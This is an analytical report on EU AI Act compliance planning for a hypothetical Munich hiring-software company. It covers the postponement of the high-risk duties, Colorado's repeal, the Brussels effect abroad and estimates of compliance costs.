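The missed deadlines were better evidence of a delay than the letter from company heads, since companies ask for more time on most laws. EAIF (2025), which represents European AI companies, said that firms would need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice, and DIGITALEUROPE later gave the same figure. The standards were still unfinished on 2 August 2025, 12 months before the original start date, so a firm could already tell that the Act would start either late or without usable standards.

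The EU had also just shown that it could postpone a law quickly. In February 2025 the Commission proposed to delay sustainability reporting for companies that had not yet started, and the delay became law in April, seven weeks later.

These signs did not always lead to a delay. The company heads had also asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties started on time in August 2025. As a substitute for the missing standards, the Commission had a code of practice that developers could sign. DIGITALEUROPE asked for a 12-month grace period on the transparency duties because guidance on them was also late. Lawmakers gave four months, only for marking AI-generated content and only for systems already on sale.

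Once the Commission proposed the delay, firms had to decide whether to rely on it. IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warned that treating a proposal as a current rule was "a poor compliance bet". Talks almost broke down in late April 2026, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026), and lawmakers reached a deal only on 7 May. A firm that stopped work in November 2025 got the date it was counting on, but for eight months the law still required it to be ready by August. Its best reason for confidence was that, without a deal before August, lawmakers would have had to defend a law that firms couldn't follow and many governments couldn't enforce.

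The proposal's final date was a better guide to the outcome than its details. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AFME, a trade body for investment banks, objected that firms would be working towards several unknown deadlines with only six months' notice of each. AFME and DIGITALEUROPE both asked for a fixed date. Pinsent Masons reported that lawmakers agreed, hoping to make the law clearer and more predictable.

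Lawmakers also rejected the Commission's plan to drop registration for systems that escape the high-risk label, according to Cooley (2026). Leaked drafts could mislead too. In May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported from a leaked text that governments would merely encourage firms to train their staff, but the final EU regulation still requires providers and users of AI to take measures that support AI literacy. The European Parliament's June vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), replaced the amendments it had adopted in March, so firms would have had to recheck any plan based on the March text. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes that check easier by marking deletions in red and additions in green.

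### How ready firms were

Survey estimates of how many firms had prepared vary widely. In Germany, Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) found that 26% of companies had begun to address the Act and 49% had not seriously engaged with it. But 36% felt well prepared, more than the 26% that had begun. Some of these firms may have had no system that the Act covers, and others were probably too optimistic.

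A year later, companies using AI were still slow to act. Vienna.at's *New AI Rules* reported a survey by the credit-data company CRIF, the consultancy EY and Business Circle, in which 64% had done little or nothing, although 73% saw a high or very high need to change their existing systems. Poland Insight's *EY* (2026) reported more activity in EY's own Polish survey, with over 70% of medium and large companies taking action, 13 percentage points more than a year before. However, that survey left out small firms, and "taking action" can mean as little as one meeting.

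Two other figures deserve less weight. Vision Compliance (2026), an advisory firm, reported in April that 78% of organisations had taken no meaningful steps, but it had counted its own clients, who presumably came because they needed help. *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) screened 50 European AI companies from public information and found that 96% had no public position on the Act, but a company can have a complete technical file without mentioning it on its website.

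By the spring of 2026 a large share of firms had probably done little to prepare, though it is unclear whether that share was a third or three quarters. The standards they were meant to follow didn't exist, so their low readiness doesn't show that they were careless. Low readiness also made a delay more likely, because governments would have had trouble enforcing a law that most firms were breaking.

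### What prepared firms said, and what they had spent

AFME's January 2026 paper shows that financial firms were still working towards August and wanted certainty quickly so that they could adjust their plans. In June, Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased with the delay. Firms that had prepared did not, as a group, complain that it had made their work worthless.

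Some observers warned about the effect on early movers. Bertuzzi (2026), in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, wrote that the proposed delay was slowing investment in compliance and unsettling people who had built careers in AI governance. Experts told him that companies might be better off preparing anyway, because early movers gain an advantage. Consumer groups and some standards bodies told the Commission that slowing down would discourage firms from investing. Testing companies have a direct interest because they sell assessments. These predictions are reasonable, but none includes a monetary estimate.

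The best cost figure is for the staff-training duty, which had applied since February 2025. In the AI Pact survey, 54% of respondents (consistent with 20 firms out of 37) said that uncertainty about what the duty required had cost them extra, even though they were already training staff. Over a third of those who answered a follow-up question put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and a sixth put it at up to €50,000. The survey had 44 self-selected respondents, nearly half of them with more than 750 employees. The duty already bound these firms, so this was ordinary compliance. Lawmakers later softened the duty without removing it, and the staff had still received some training.

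Claims of greater harm are less well supported. Helzer and Torres wrote in June 2025 that the Act was "already penalizing developers and small businesses". Only the bans and the staff-training duty applied then, so most of any such harm would have had to come from firms preparing early. In March 2026, nearly 50 industry organisations asked for a separate law that would only postpone the deadlines (O'Shea, 2026, *Industry calls on European Parliament to intervene on AI Act*). They argued that hurried negotiations would waste the chance to simplify the text, not that their members had wasted money.

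The delay changed the value of some planned work. A firm that had hired consultants to interpret the accuracy requirement before a standard existed may have to redo that work when the standard appears. A list of its AI systems, a record of its training data or a procedure for handling complaints would still be useful, because none of the changes affected the need for them.

### Colorado's repeal

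Firms had clear warning that Colorado's first AI Act would change. When Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, he published a letter stating his reservations and urging legislators to amend it before it applied on 1 February 2026. They tried in spring 2025 and failed. In a special session that August they still couldn't agree on a new text, so they moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, less than seven weeks before that date, the legislature replaced the Act with SB 26-189.

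The 2024 Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Users would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The replacement relies mainly on disclosure and human review. An employer that had listed which of its tools influence hiring could reuse the list, because both laws start from whether a tool influences such decisions. An employer that had paid for a full impact assessment in the spring of 2026 could still use the parts that might help in a discrimination case, but the rest no longer had any legal use in Colorado.

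A firm that waited did well here, at least on cost, but it took a risk, because the old Act was still the law until 14 May and the date was only weeks away.

### Overtime pay and retirement advice in the United States

Better evidence of what firms spend on rules that never take effect comes from outside AI. In May 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule to raise the salary below which employers must generally pay overtime to salaried staff from $455 to $913 a week, starting on 1 December. Twenty-one states sued in September, and on 22 November a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule nationwide.

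By then many employers had acted. Walmart had raised the starting salary of assistant managers from $45,000 to $48,500, just above the new threshold of $47,476 a year ($913 a week), and it kept the raise. In *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage*, the economist Simon Quach found from payroll records that salaries still clustered at the new threshold although the rule never took effect. Employers find it hard to take back a raise they have announced. Some universities cancelled planned raises for postdoctoral researchers, while the National Institutes of Health went ahead with higher stipends. The Labor Department later set a lower threshold of $684 a week from January 2020, so an employer that had moved everybody to $913 had gone well beyond what the law eventually required. Workers' groups were the main objectors, and the Texas AFL-CIO, a union federation, tried to join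 the case to defend the rule.

The department's fiduciary rule, also from 2016, required people who advise on retirement savings to put the client's interest first, and it restricted commissions. The department moved the first application date from April to June 2017 and put off the remaining conditions until July 2019. In March 2018 a federal appeals court struck the whole rule down.

Deloitte's *The DOL Fiduciary Rule* (2017) estimated that 21 financial firms spent about $595 million on compliance before June 2017, or roughly $28 million each. The firms reported their own costs, and the study was for SIFMA, a trade body that was suing to overturn the rule, so the figure may be too high. Still, it measures money actually spent, and the debate over the AI Act has produced little comparable data.

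Some of the money was wasted. Merrill Lynch had stopped offering most commission-based retirement accounts because of the rule, then brought them back in 2018. Other work remained useful because the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its own best-interest standard for brokers in 2019, which firms had to meet by June 2020. The rule also changed the market before it fully applied. Mark Egan, Shan Ge and Johnny Tang found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales of high-cost variable annuities, a kind of retirement investment, fell by 52%. After the court's decision, AARP, which represents older Americans, and three states tried to join the lawsuit to defend the rule, but the court turned them down.

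### Two postponed environmental laws in the EU

The EU's deforestation law requires companies that sell goods such as cocoa, coffee and palm oil to prove that the goods do not come from recently cleared forest. It was due to apply from 30 December 2024. Lawmakers postponed it by a year, and then in December 2025 by another year, after the Commission warned that its computer system might not cope with all the declarations. Nestlé, Ferrero and Olam Agri were among the companies that objected to the second delay. They had already invested in tracing their supplies, and a delay helps competitors that have not.

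After the April 2025 postponement in sustainability reporting, lawmakers rewrote the law to cover only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, which released most of the companies in the original plan. Many of the largest companies had already published their first reports. A mid-sized company that used the postponement to prepare more slowly would have saved money compared with one that prepared on schedule, although banks and large customers may still ask it for some of the same data.

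### Whether December 2027 will hold

Some of the problems that delayed the old date for hiring software also affect the new one. If firms need 12 months with finished standards, the standards would have to be ready by 2 December 2026, but in July all but one were still unfinished. The Munich company will therefore probably get less than a year with some of the standards it needs. Guidance on how to monitor a product after its sale isn't due until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start.

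The date may hold because lawmakers chose it to give firms the certainty they wanted. AFME had asked for an automatic extension if the standards and guidelines weren't complete by the end of 2026, but lawmakers didn't include one. Another delay would need a new proposal and votes in both Parliament and the Council. The last amendment took just over eight months, so a similar one would have to start by about the end of March 2027 to pass in time. An amendment that only postpones the date can pass much faster, as happened with sustainability reporting, so a delay would still be possible if nothing had been proposed by then.

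### Warning signs that a date or text will move

Most of the cases above are rules that were delayed, rewritten or withdrawn, which makes the signs look more reliable than they are. Companies can test the list against rules that went ahead unchanged, such as the duties for general-purpose models, before relying on it.

- The standards, guidance or computer systems that firms need will not be ready a year before the application date. This was true of high-risk AI, and the deforestation law had a similar problem.
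- A public body has missed a deadline that the law set for it. In February 2026 the Commission missed its date for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, its second miss, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026).
- No substitute exists for the missing support. Where there is a code of practice, the date is more likely to hold.
- A government that votes on the law has asked for a delay, as Poland did. Requests from companies alone are weaker evidence, and an official denial is weak evidence the other way.
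- The person who signed the law asked for changes at the time.
- The date has moved before. Colorado's law, the deforestation law and the fiduciary rule all changed again after their first postponement.
- A court could rule before the application date. The states that sued over overtime pay did so ten weeks before the rule was due, and xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law is a current example.
- The same legislature has recently postponed a similar law.
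- Both regulators and industry dislike one part of a proposed amendment, or each wants it for a different reason. That part may change even if the rest passes, so a firm should plan around the latest possible date and treat the other details as a draft.

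## Judging whether the EU's approach will spread to other countries

The Munich company can reuse more of its German technical file in Brazil if EU rules spread abroad. The law professor Anu Bradford named this spread the Brussels effect in 2012. It can be de facto, when firms apply EU rules worldwide though no other government asks them to, or de jure, when other governments copy the rules. A company should forecast the two separately, because the de facto effect depends on costs and customers and the de jure effect depends on legislatures.

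### When a firm sells one version everywhere

The most detailed forecast for AI is *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), written while the AI Act was still a draft. It starts with firms that sell in several countries, because a firm with only local customers would not take EU rules abroad. EU chemicals rules spread because the chemicals industry is global, while EU metals rules did not, because most metal firms sell in one region.

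The firm first decides whether to stay in the EU. A large market makes leaving expensive, and Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of world AI sales at 15% or more. It also matters whether European buyers can avoid the Act by buying abroad. A German employer can't do this with foreign hiring software, because the Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU. But a firm can withdraw from one use and keep the rest of the market. In 2022 OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 barred applications that helped decide who was eligible for a job or a loan, both uses that the draft Act classed as high-risk.

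A firm that stays then compares its profits outside the EU with one version and with two. Selling the EU version everywhere is better if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

where R₁ is what the EU version earns abroad and V₁ is the yearly cost of meeting EU rules for those extra customers. R₂ and V₂ are the same figures for a separate foreign version, F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with it, and D is the cost of maintaining a second product. The fixed cost of EU compliance appears on neither side because the firm has already paid it.

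Suppose, with invented figures, that the Munich company's EU version would earn €400,000 in Brazil and need €30,000 of extra monitoring and support, leaving €370,000. A separate Brazilian version would earn €410,000 but cost €5,000 in monitoring, €15,000 in local legal work and €40,000 in upkeep, leaving €350,000, so the company would sell only the EU version. If upkeep cost only €10,000, the Brazilian version would leave €380,000 and the company would sell both.

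The cost of maintaining separate versions for different markets depends mostly on how early in development the versions have to separate. Tesla met a European rule on driver assistance by cutting some Autopilot functions with a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Following a rule in only one market is much more expensive when the firm has to collect new data and train a new model.

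### Which parts of a conformity assessment would travel

The Act's high-risk duties differ a lot on this test. Risk management and documentation are mostly fixed costs, so a company that has done this work for Germany can reuse it elsewhere at little extra cost, and some foreign customers will like having the documents. Work on accuracy and security usually changes the underlying model, which all customers share. Siegmann and Anderljung thought these duties were reasonably likely to spread through firms' own choices.

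They were less sure about the duties on data. Retraining on more representative data encourages a firm to keep one version, but the Act also expects the data to suit the place where customers will use the system. If that means training on data about European applicants, the company needs a different model for Brazil. Human oversight is also harder to extend to other countries, because its cost can grow with the number of customers.

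The final formal steps (the declaration of conformity, the CE mark and the entry in the EU database) are unlikely to spread to other countries without government help. In Brazil, for example, they have no legal function unless the government gives them one. A company could therefore apply most of the EU's requirements worldwide while its assessment had legal effect only in Europe.

### The forecasts made in 2022

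Siegmann and Anderljung judged each group of AI systems on how likely firms were to apply the EU's rules outside Europe.

| AI use | 2022 forecast that firms would apply EU rules abroad | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, toys, machinery | Likely, where the Act adds new duties | Device makers tend to sell one product worldwide, and repeating safety studies is expensive |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see compliance as a sign of quality and on how regional the market is |
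| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Depends on whether the final Act covers them and whether compliance means retraining |
| Biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps | Buyers want proof that sensitive tools can be trusted |
| Credit scoring, education, policing, infrastructure | Unlikely | Mostly regional markets or government customers |
| Notices on chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some, but weak | A firm can cheaply show the notice only in Europe |
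| Banned practices | Mostly unlikely | Firms simply don't offer the product in Europe |

The forecasts use words instead of percentages, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them, and most can't be tested until the high-risk duties apply. The Munich company should treat the "plausible" forecast for hiring software as an open question whose answer depends on its own customers. Requests from employers in Brazil for the European file would be better evidence than the forecast.

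Siegmann and Anderljung described four ways other governments might come to copy the EU's approach. A country may use the EU text as a blueprint. The EU may promote its approach through treaties and international standards bodies. Companies that already follow EU rules may lobby their own governments to impose them on local rivals. The EU may also reward countries that adopt equivalent rules, for instance with easier trade.

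In "The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected the EU's approach to spread mainly through governments choosing to use it as a blueprint. They thought other countries were more likely to copy the list of requirements for high-risk systems than the use of a single law covering all sectors. They expected smaller countries that trade heavily with the EU to be the most likely to follow. They thought China was more likely to borrow from the EU than the US federal government was, though they saw more chance of influence on US states, especially California. They thought the EU was unlikely to spread its AI rules by offering trade rewards. They found only one clear case of an EU rule spreading through company lobbying, an environmental management scheme that became the basis for an international standard in 1996.

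### What other governments have done

South Korea is the closest match to the EU so far. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, described its AI Basic Act as the second comprehensive regime after the EU's. Eichen, in *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, described it as following the EU Act and Colorado's 2024 law. The Korean law's duties for "high-impact" AI look similar to the EU's, covering risk management, human oversight, explanations, user protection and records.

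South Korea's procedure differs from the EU's. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of high-impact AI need only "make efforts" to assess its effect on fundamental rights before building it into a product. The law has no equivalent of the CE mark, and its administrative fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,000. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, guidance from the US Commerce Department, calls the EU model more prescriptive but still tells exporters to check their products before launch.

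South Korea also follows California in applying extra duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Legislators can borrow from several places at once, so a law that resembles the EU's in one part may follow another country's in another part.

박 (2026), in *AI 개발해 내부서만 쓰면 규제 제외?*, reported a concern that a Korean bank could fall outside the high-impact rules if it built its own loan-screening AI and used it only internally, because it would not be supplying an AI product to others. The EU Act, by contrast, covers firms that develop high-risk systems for their own use. An employer that built its own CV-ranking tool might therefore face full duties in Germany and none in South Korea, which would weaken one reason for Korean employers to ask for European paperwork.

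The Munich company could also face a duty in South Korea that its European file wouldn't help it meet. Foreign firms without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if they meet any of several tests, such as earning at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year. The company has €12 million in sales, nearly all from AI, so it could meet that test if worldwide revenue counts.

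South Korea is already revising its AI Basic Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would extend the high-impact list beyond hiring to allocating work and managing staff, which the EU Act already covers. Another would exempt simple photo edits from labelling. In November the government said it would rely first on the AI Basic Act and existing laws, and pass separate laws only for gaps such as defence (서울신문, *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비*, 2026).

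Brazil has moved closer to the EU's approach than Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022. They expected it to regulate sector by sector, as the lower house then proposed. The Senate's bill instead covers all sectors, sorts systems by risk and requires an impact assessment for high-risk ones, which include tools that screen job applicants.

Canada's government proposed a law on "high-impact" AI systems in 2022, but the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes research and use, asks companies to cooperate with the government and contains no fines. The UK has left AI to existing regulators, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected.

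| Jurisdiction | Position in December 2026 | Check required before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | General law in force, with a grace period on most fines | No, only an effort to assess impact |
| Brazil | Risk-based bill through the Senate | Impact assessment for high-risk systems, if it passes |
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025 | No |
| Japan | Promotion law without fines | No |
| UK | No general AI law | No |
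| China | Separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Yes for some public services, by security assessment |
| US states | Notices and human review in Colorado; safety frameworks and incident reports in California and New York; outside audits in Illinois | No |

China checks some systems before release. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. These requirements are largely meant to control content, so an EU technical file would do little to satisfy them. Siegmann and Anderljung had warned that China was already moving ahead with its own rules, which left less room for European influence.

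Colorado's 2024 Act, since repealed, was the US law closest to the EU's approach. The 2022 forecast also included a scenario in which companies facing strict state laws would press Congress for a similar national law. Since then, the national debate has mostly been about overriding the state laws.

None of the seven jurisdictions in the table has enacted an equivalent of the EU's conformity assessment. But Vietnam, which is not in the table, passed an AI law in December 2025 that provides for conformity assessment of high-risk systems. The forecast that other countries would copy the EU's requirements has held up better than any hope that they would copy its assessment procedure. Similar requirements don't prove that the EU influenced them, though. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that two governments may write similar rules because they face the same problem.

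### What happened with GDPR

Politicians who expected the AI Act to spread often had in mind the precedent of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that began to apply on 25 May 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung report a count by the law professor Graham Greenleaf in which 145 countries, including EU members, had comprehensive privacy laws by 2021. In 2019 and 2020, 13 countries passed their first such law and 13 more updated theirs, nearly all under GDPR's influence.

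An earlier study by Greenleaf, from 2012, gives better evidence of copying. Greenleaf took ten features of the EU's 1995 privacy directive that went beyond older international agreements and looked for them in 33 laws outside Europe. Nineteen of the laws had at least seven of the features, and 13 had at least nine. Countries could have arrived at a general right to privacy on their own, but so many shared details are hard to explain without the EU text.

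It is less clear what companies did outside Europe. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2020), in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. Web pages often contact other companies' servers to load adverts, videos or tracking tools. The researchers counted those companies' domains, and the cookies they set, before and after GDPR applied. They treated a site as European if its address ended in a European country code such as .de.

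| Change after GDPR applied | Sites for EU audiences | Sites for other audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Outside domains contacted | −8.1% | −2.4% |
| Outside domains that set cookies | −12.8% | −5.5% |

Sites aimed at other countries cut domains by roughly a third as much as European sites did, and cookies by somewhat under half as much. The effect on domains didn't last. From the trends after May 2018, Peukert and colleagues estimated that non-European sites would return to their old number of domains within four months and European sites within 22 months. The fall in cookies looked more durable.

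The study has no clean comparison group, because GDPR can bind a site anywhere if it targets people in Europe. A site with a non-European address might have had European customers and been legally required to comply. The researchers therefore don't claim that GDPR caused the changes. They ran the same test on the previous year and found changes of under 1%, which makes a coincidence of timing less likely.

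Two further results fit the reasoning that companies with separate versions of a product change mainly the European one, while companies with a single version change it for everyone. Among companies that ran separate sites for different countries, the European sites cut their outside connections by about eight percentage points more than the others. In a smaller sample of 775 websites, the same site changed by almost the same amount for visitors in the EU (−16.7%) and the United States (−16.6%). If the Munich company runs one system for all its customers, its European changes will probably reach Brazil even if it never decides to export them.

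The study also found no sign that websites changed before 25 May 2018, although the law had been public for two years. Peukert and colleagues point out that early compliance would have cost sites advertising income.

Companies have sometimes deliberately kept lower standards outside the EU. When WhatsApp changed its privacy terms in January 2021, some of the most criticised changes applied only to users outside Europe.

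### Why privacy law may have travelled more easily

Countries can benefit from copying GDPR. The European Commission can decide that a country protects personal data adequately, and companies may then send data there from the EU without extra safeguards. Japan strengthened its law and obtained such a decision. The AI Act offers no similar benefit, so a government that copies its conformity assessment does not automatically gain any advantage for its exporters.

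Siegmann and Anderljung judged the AI Act's scope to be narrower than GDPR's, although the Act does cover foreign makers whose systems' output is used in the EU. GDPR binds a foreign firm that offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there, and it pushes the firm to extend the duties to its suppliers. Microsoft, for example, required all its suppliers to comply, which put pressure on Australian software firms with no European customers. Privacy rules also affect how a firm collects data from the start, which makes it expensive to maintain two versions of a product.

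A country can enforce a privacy law with a single regulator, but assessing AI products requires technical standards, trained assessors where self-assessment isn't enough, and authorities that can inspect products. The EU had not finished putting these in place by its first deadline, which makes its approach less attractive to smaller countries with fewer engineers.

The contrary view is that the EU's product rules do spread, but slowly. Many of the EU's 29 product safety laws influenced rules in Africa, Asia, Oceania and South America, and New Zealand accepts the CE mark in its regulations. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 law on liability for defective products, and those in the Asia-Pacific region did so 7 to 15 years after the EU. With a similar delay after the AI Act's adoption in 2024, copies would appear between 2031 and 2039, so the December 2026 count may be too early.

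GDPR may also get too much credit for the spread of privacy law. The Council of Europe, a separate body with more members than the EU, opened a binding privacy treaty in 1981, and some scholars think it deserves part of the credit for later privacy laws. On this view, privacy law had almost 40 years to spread before GDPR applied, so it is an unfair standard for the AI Act, which was adopted in 2024. Many countries copied the liability law, but few cases under it reached court, so a company that finds an EU-style law abroad still has to forecast whether anybody will enforce it.

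### Whether the postponement weakens the EU's influence

*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (January 2026), a brief from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, argued that announcing strict AI rules and then delaying them would damage the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter, and that other countries might go ahead with alternatives. This is a prediction, and the brief names no country that changed its plans because of the delay.

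The dates give little reason to think the EU's delay was a main cause of decisions elsewhere. South Korea passed its law in December 2024, Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 and Japan chose a law without fines in May 2025, all before the Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. Colorado repealed its law after the proposal, but the pressure to do so began earlier.

The postponement could still matter for countries that haven't decided whether to follow the EU. Some governments copy a law because it looks well made, and others wait to see whether it works. Those that wait will now have no results from the EU's rules on high-risk systems before 2028. South Korea, whose duties already apply, may offer useful experience sooner, even if it imposes few fines.

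The delay could also help the EU's approach spread. Funcas accepts that the extra time would probably improve enforcement and legal certainty, and Siegmann and Anderljung list well-made rules among the conditions for others to follow. A country thinking of copying the EU's assessments would probably prefer a system with finished standards. The delay will probably reduce the EU's influence somewhat over the next two years, but the EU could recover it if the standards turn out well.

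### A worked estimate for Brazil

The Munich company wants to know how likely its European assessment is to count in Brazil. Three things have to happen for it to count. All the probabilities here are illustrative.

1. Brazil adopts an AI law covering hiring software by the end of 2027. The company keeps its earlier figure of 50%.
2. That law requires an assessment before sale. The Senate's bill points that way, but most countries that have legislated so far chose something lighter, so the company says 40%.
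3. Brazil accepts EU assessments as proof. This normally takes a separate decision or a trade agreement, so the company says 20%.

The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4%. Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. A change that makes one step more likely can make a later one less likely. If the lower house weakens the bill to win votes, the chance of a law might rise to 70% while the chance that it requires an assessment falls to 20%. The chance of all three is then 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2.8%, so the company's European certificate is less likely to be useful even though the bill is more likely to pass.

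The European file may be useful even if Brazil doesn't formally accept it. Suppose a Brazilian assessment would cost €50,000 from scratch, and reusing the European documents would halve that. In the 4% case, where Brazil accepts the European assessment, the company saves the full €50,000, an expected saving of €2,000. In the 16% case, where Brazil requires its own assessment (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8), it saves €25,000, an expected saving of €4,000. The total expected saving is €6,000, two-thirds of which comes from documents the company can translate and adapt. This is a reason to keep the parts specific to German applicants in a separate annex.

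## Estimating what it costs to prepare

The Munich company assumed that a Brazilian assessment would cost €50,000. It needs a better figure for its European budget, but published estimates for a small firm with one high-risk system range from about €6,000 to €600,000. Much of the gap comes from what each estimate leaves out, so the company can split the work into parts and check which parts each estimate covers.

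### The parts of the bill

Most European figures go back to two documents from 2021. The first is the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone, wrote for the European Commission. CEPS later explained its numbers in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The second is the Commission's own *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which used the study and accompanied the draft Act. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) warned that the two should be treated as separate sources, because the Commission left out some costs that the consultants had counted.

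The table combines amounts from both documents with some from the Commission's November 2025 staff paper.

| Part | Published estimate | When the firm pays | What the cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and classification | About €100 for registration | Once, then for each new system | Number of AI tools |
| Documentation | About €8,000 per system | Once, with updates after major changes | Number of systems |
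| Quality management | €193,000–330,000 to set up, €71,400 a year to maintain | Both | Mostly fixed |
| Testing of data and accuracy | About €13,500 per system | Again after major retraining | Number of models |
| Outside assessment | €3,000–7,500 per system, plus audit days | Before sale, with yearly audits | Number of products that need it |
| Human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year, paid by the user | Every year | Number of users |
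| Staff training | Up to €1,000 per company on average | Every year | Number of staff |

The 2021 costing has no separate line for the provider's own monitoring after a sale. The company would have to estimate that cost from its records, such as the hours it already spends on complaints and error reports.

A technical file for a hiring tool takes roughly as much work in a firm of 80 people as in a firm of 80,000. The European Commission accepted that such costs would burden small firms more, but noted that large firms also pay again for each new system. Having many customers for the same system helps a provider most. If the Munich company trained a separate model for every employer, it would have to repeat the data tests for each one.

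### How 17% became 4–5%

The consultants assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated the hours each task would take for such a system and multiplied them by average wages in the information and communication sector. The results were €2,763 for data, €4,390 for records, €3,627 for information to users, €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, and €7,764 for human oversight. The total is €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

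Commission officials left accuracy work out of the estimate because any careful maker already checks that its product works, and they left out human oversight because the user pays for it. That brought the estimate to €10,780. They then subtracted about a third for other work that firms would do anyway, which gave €6,000–7,000. They called this 4–5% of the development cost, although the exact range is 3.5–4.1%.

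For systems that need an outside assessor, officials added €3,000–7,500 for a document review, or 2–5% of the development cost. Adding that to the 4–5% gives the often-quoted figure of 6–10% of investment. Hiring software doesn't need an outside assessor, so only the 4–5% applies to the Munich company.

These percentages are easy to misuse. If the company spent €3 million developing its ranking software, 4–5% would be €120,000–150,000, but the hours behind the estimate cost at most €7,000. A large system probably takes longer to document than a small one, but the method doesn't show that the hours rise in proportion to the development budget. A safer estimate starts from the hours and uses the firm's own wages.

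Sources also disagree about whether these costs recur. The impact assessment lists the supplier's costs as one-off, while DataGuidance, a legal research service, describes the study's total of about €30,000 as annual. The four items that fall on a supplier come to €21,513. Over five years, the company would pay €21,513 if the costs are one-off and €107,565 if they are annual. Testing probably recurs nearly every year for a product that changes often, while most of the documentation should need only updates.

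The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion and approved a revised version in 2021. All these figures are estimates made before the rule applies. Actual costs can't be measured until firms have complied with the high-risk duties. In environmental policy, advance estimates have often differed widely from measured costs.

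### The cost of a quality system

The impact assessment's totals leave out the largest item in the table, the cost of setting up a quality management system. Commission staff defended the omission in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), arguing that most companies making AI already had such systems, so counting the cost would be "misleading".

Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* puts the cost to a small firm with one high-risk system at up to €400,000. Mueller wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, which technology companies help fund. The €400,000 appears to be the consultants' highest estimate for set-up, €330,000, plus €71,400 for a year's maintenance.

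The €31 billion estimate is much less defensible. The highest forecast in the impact assessment puts total EU investment in AI at €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion. Mueller's total therefore depends on two assumptions, that every AI system is high-risk and that firms do none of the required work already. CEPS objected to both. If 10% of systems are high-risk, as CEPS assumed, the total falls to about €3 billion before subtracting the work that firms already do.

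CEPS also called the €400,000 figure too high, but its own numbers support that amount for a firm with no quality system. Its better point is that such a firm pays the full amount only once, because later products can use the same system. A maker of medical devices will already have a quality system, while an 80-person software company may have only part of one, such as written procedures for security and data protection.

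The simplified quality system now open to the Munich company should cost less. In its 2025 staff paper, the European Commission estimated that about 7,000 more companies would qualify, but it didn't estimate the saving.

### Newer figures from 2025 and 2026

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, October 2026) quotes a Commission estimate of €23,850–40,400 per system. The estimate covers systems whose makers already follow product-safety and quality-management rules, and Mills expects other makers to pay more. The range is nearly three times the €9,000–14,500 total of the 2021 figures for compliance and an outside check. But Mills cites no Commission document for it, and the Commission's November 2025 costing still used the 2021 amounts. The new range is therefore best treated as unconfirmed, and as a minimum for a company without a quality system.

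DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology trade body, gave much higher figures while lobbying for changes to the Act. It put the cost for a small or medium-sized firm at up to €319,000 initially and €150,000 a year afterwards, and attributed both figures to the Commission's analysis. The first is within the consultants' range for a new quality system, but the second is about twice their maintenance figure. DIGITALEUROPE also cited studies that put the initial cost at €600,000 with certification and staff, equal to 30–40% of profits. That percentage only fits a firm with annual profits of €1.5–2 million.

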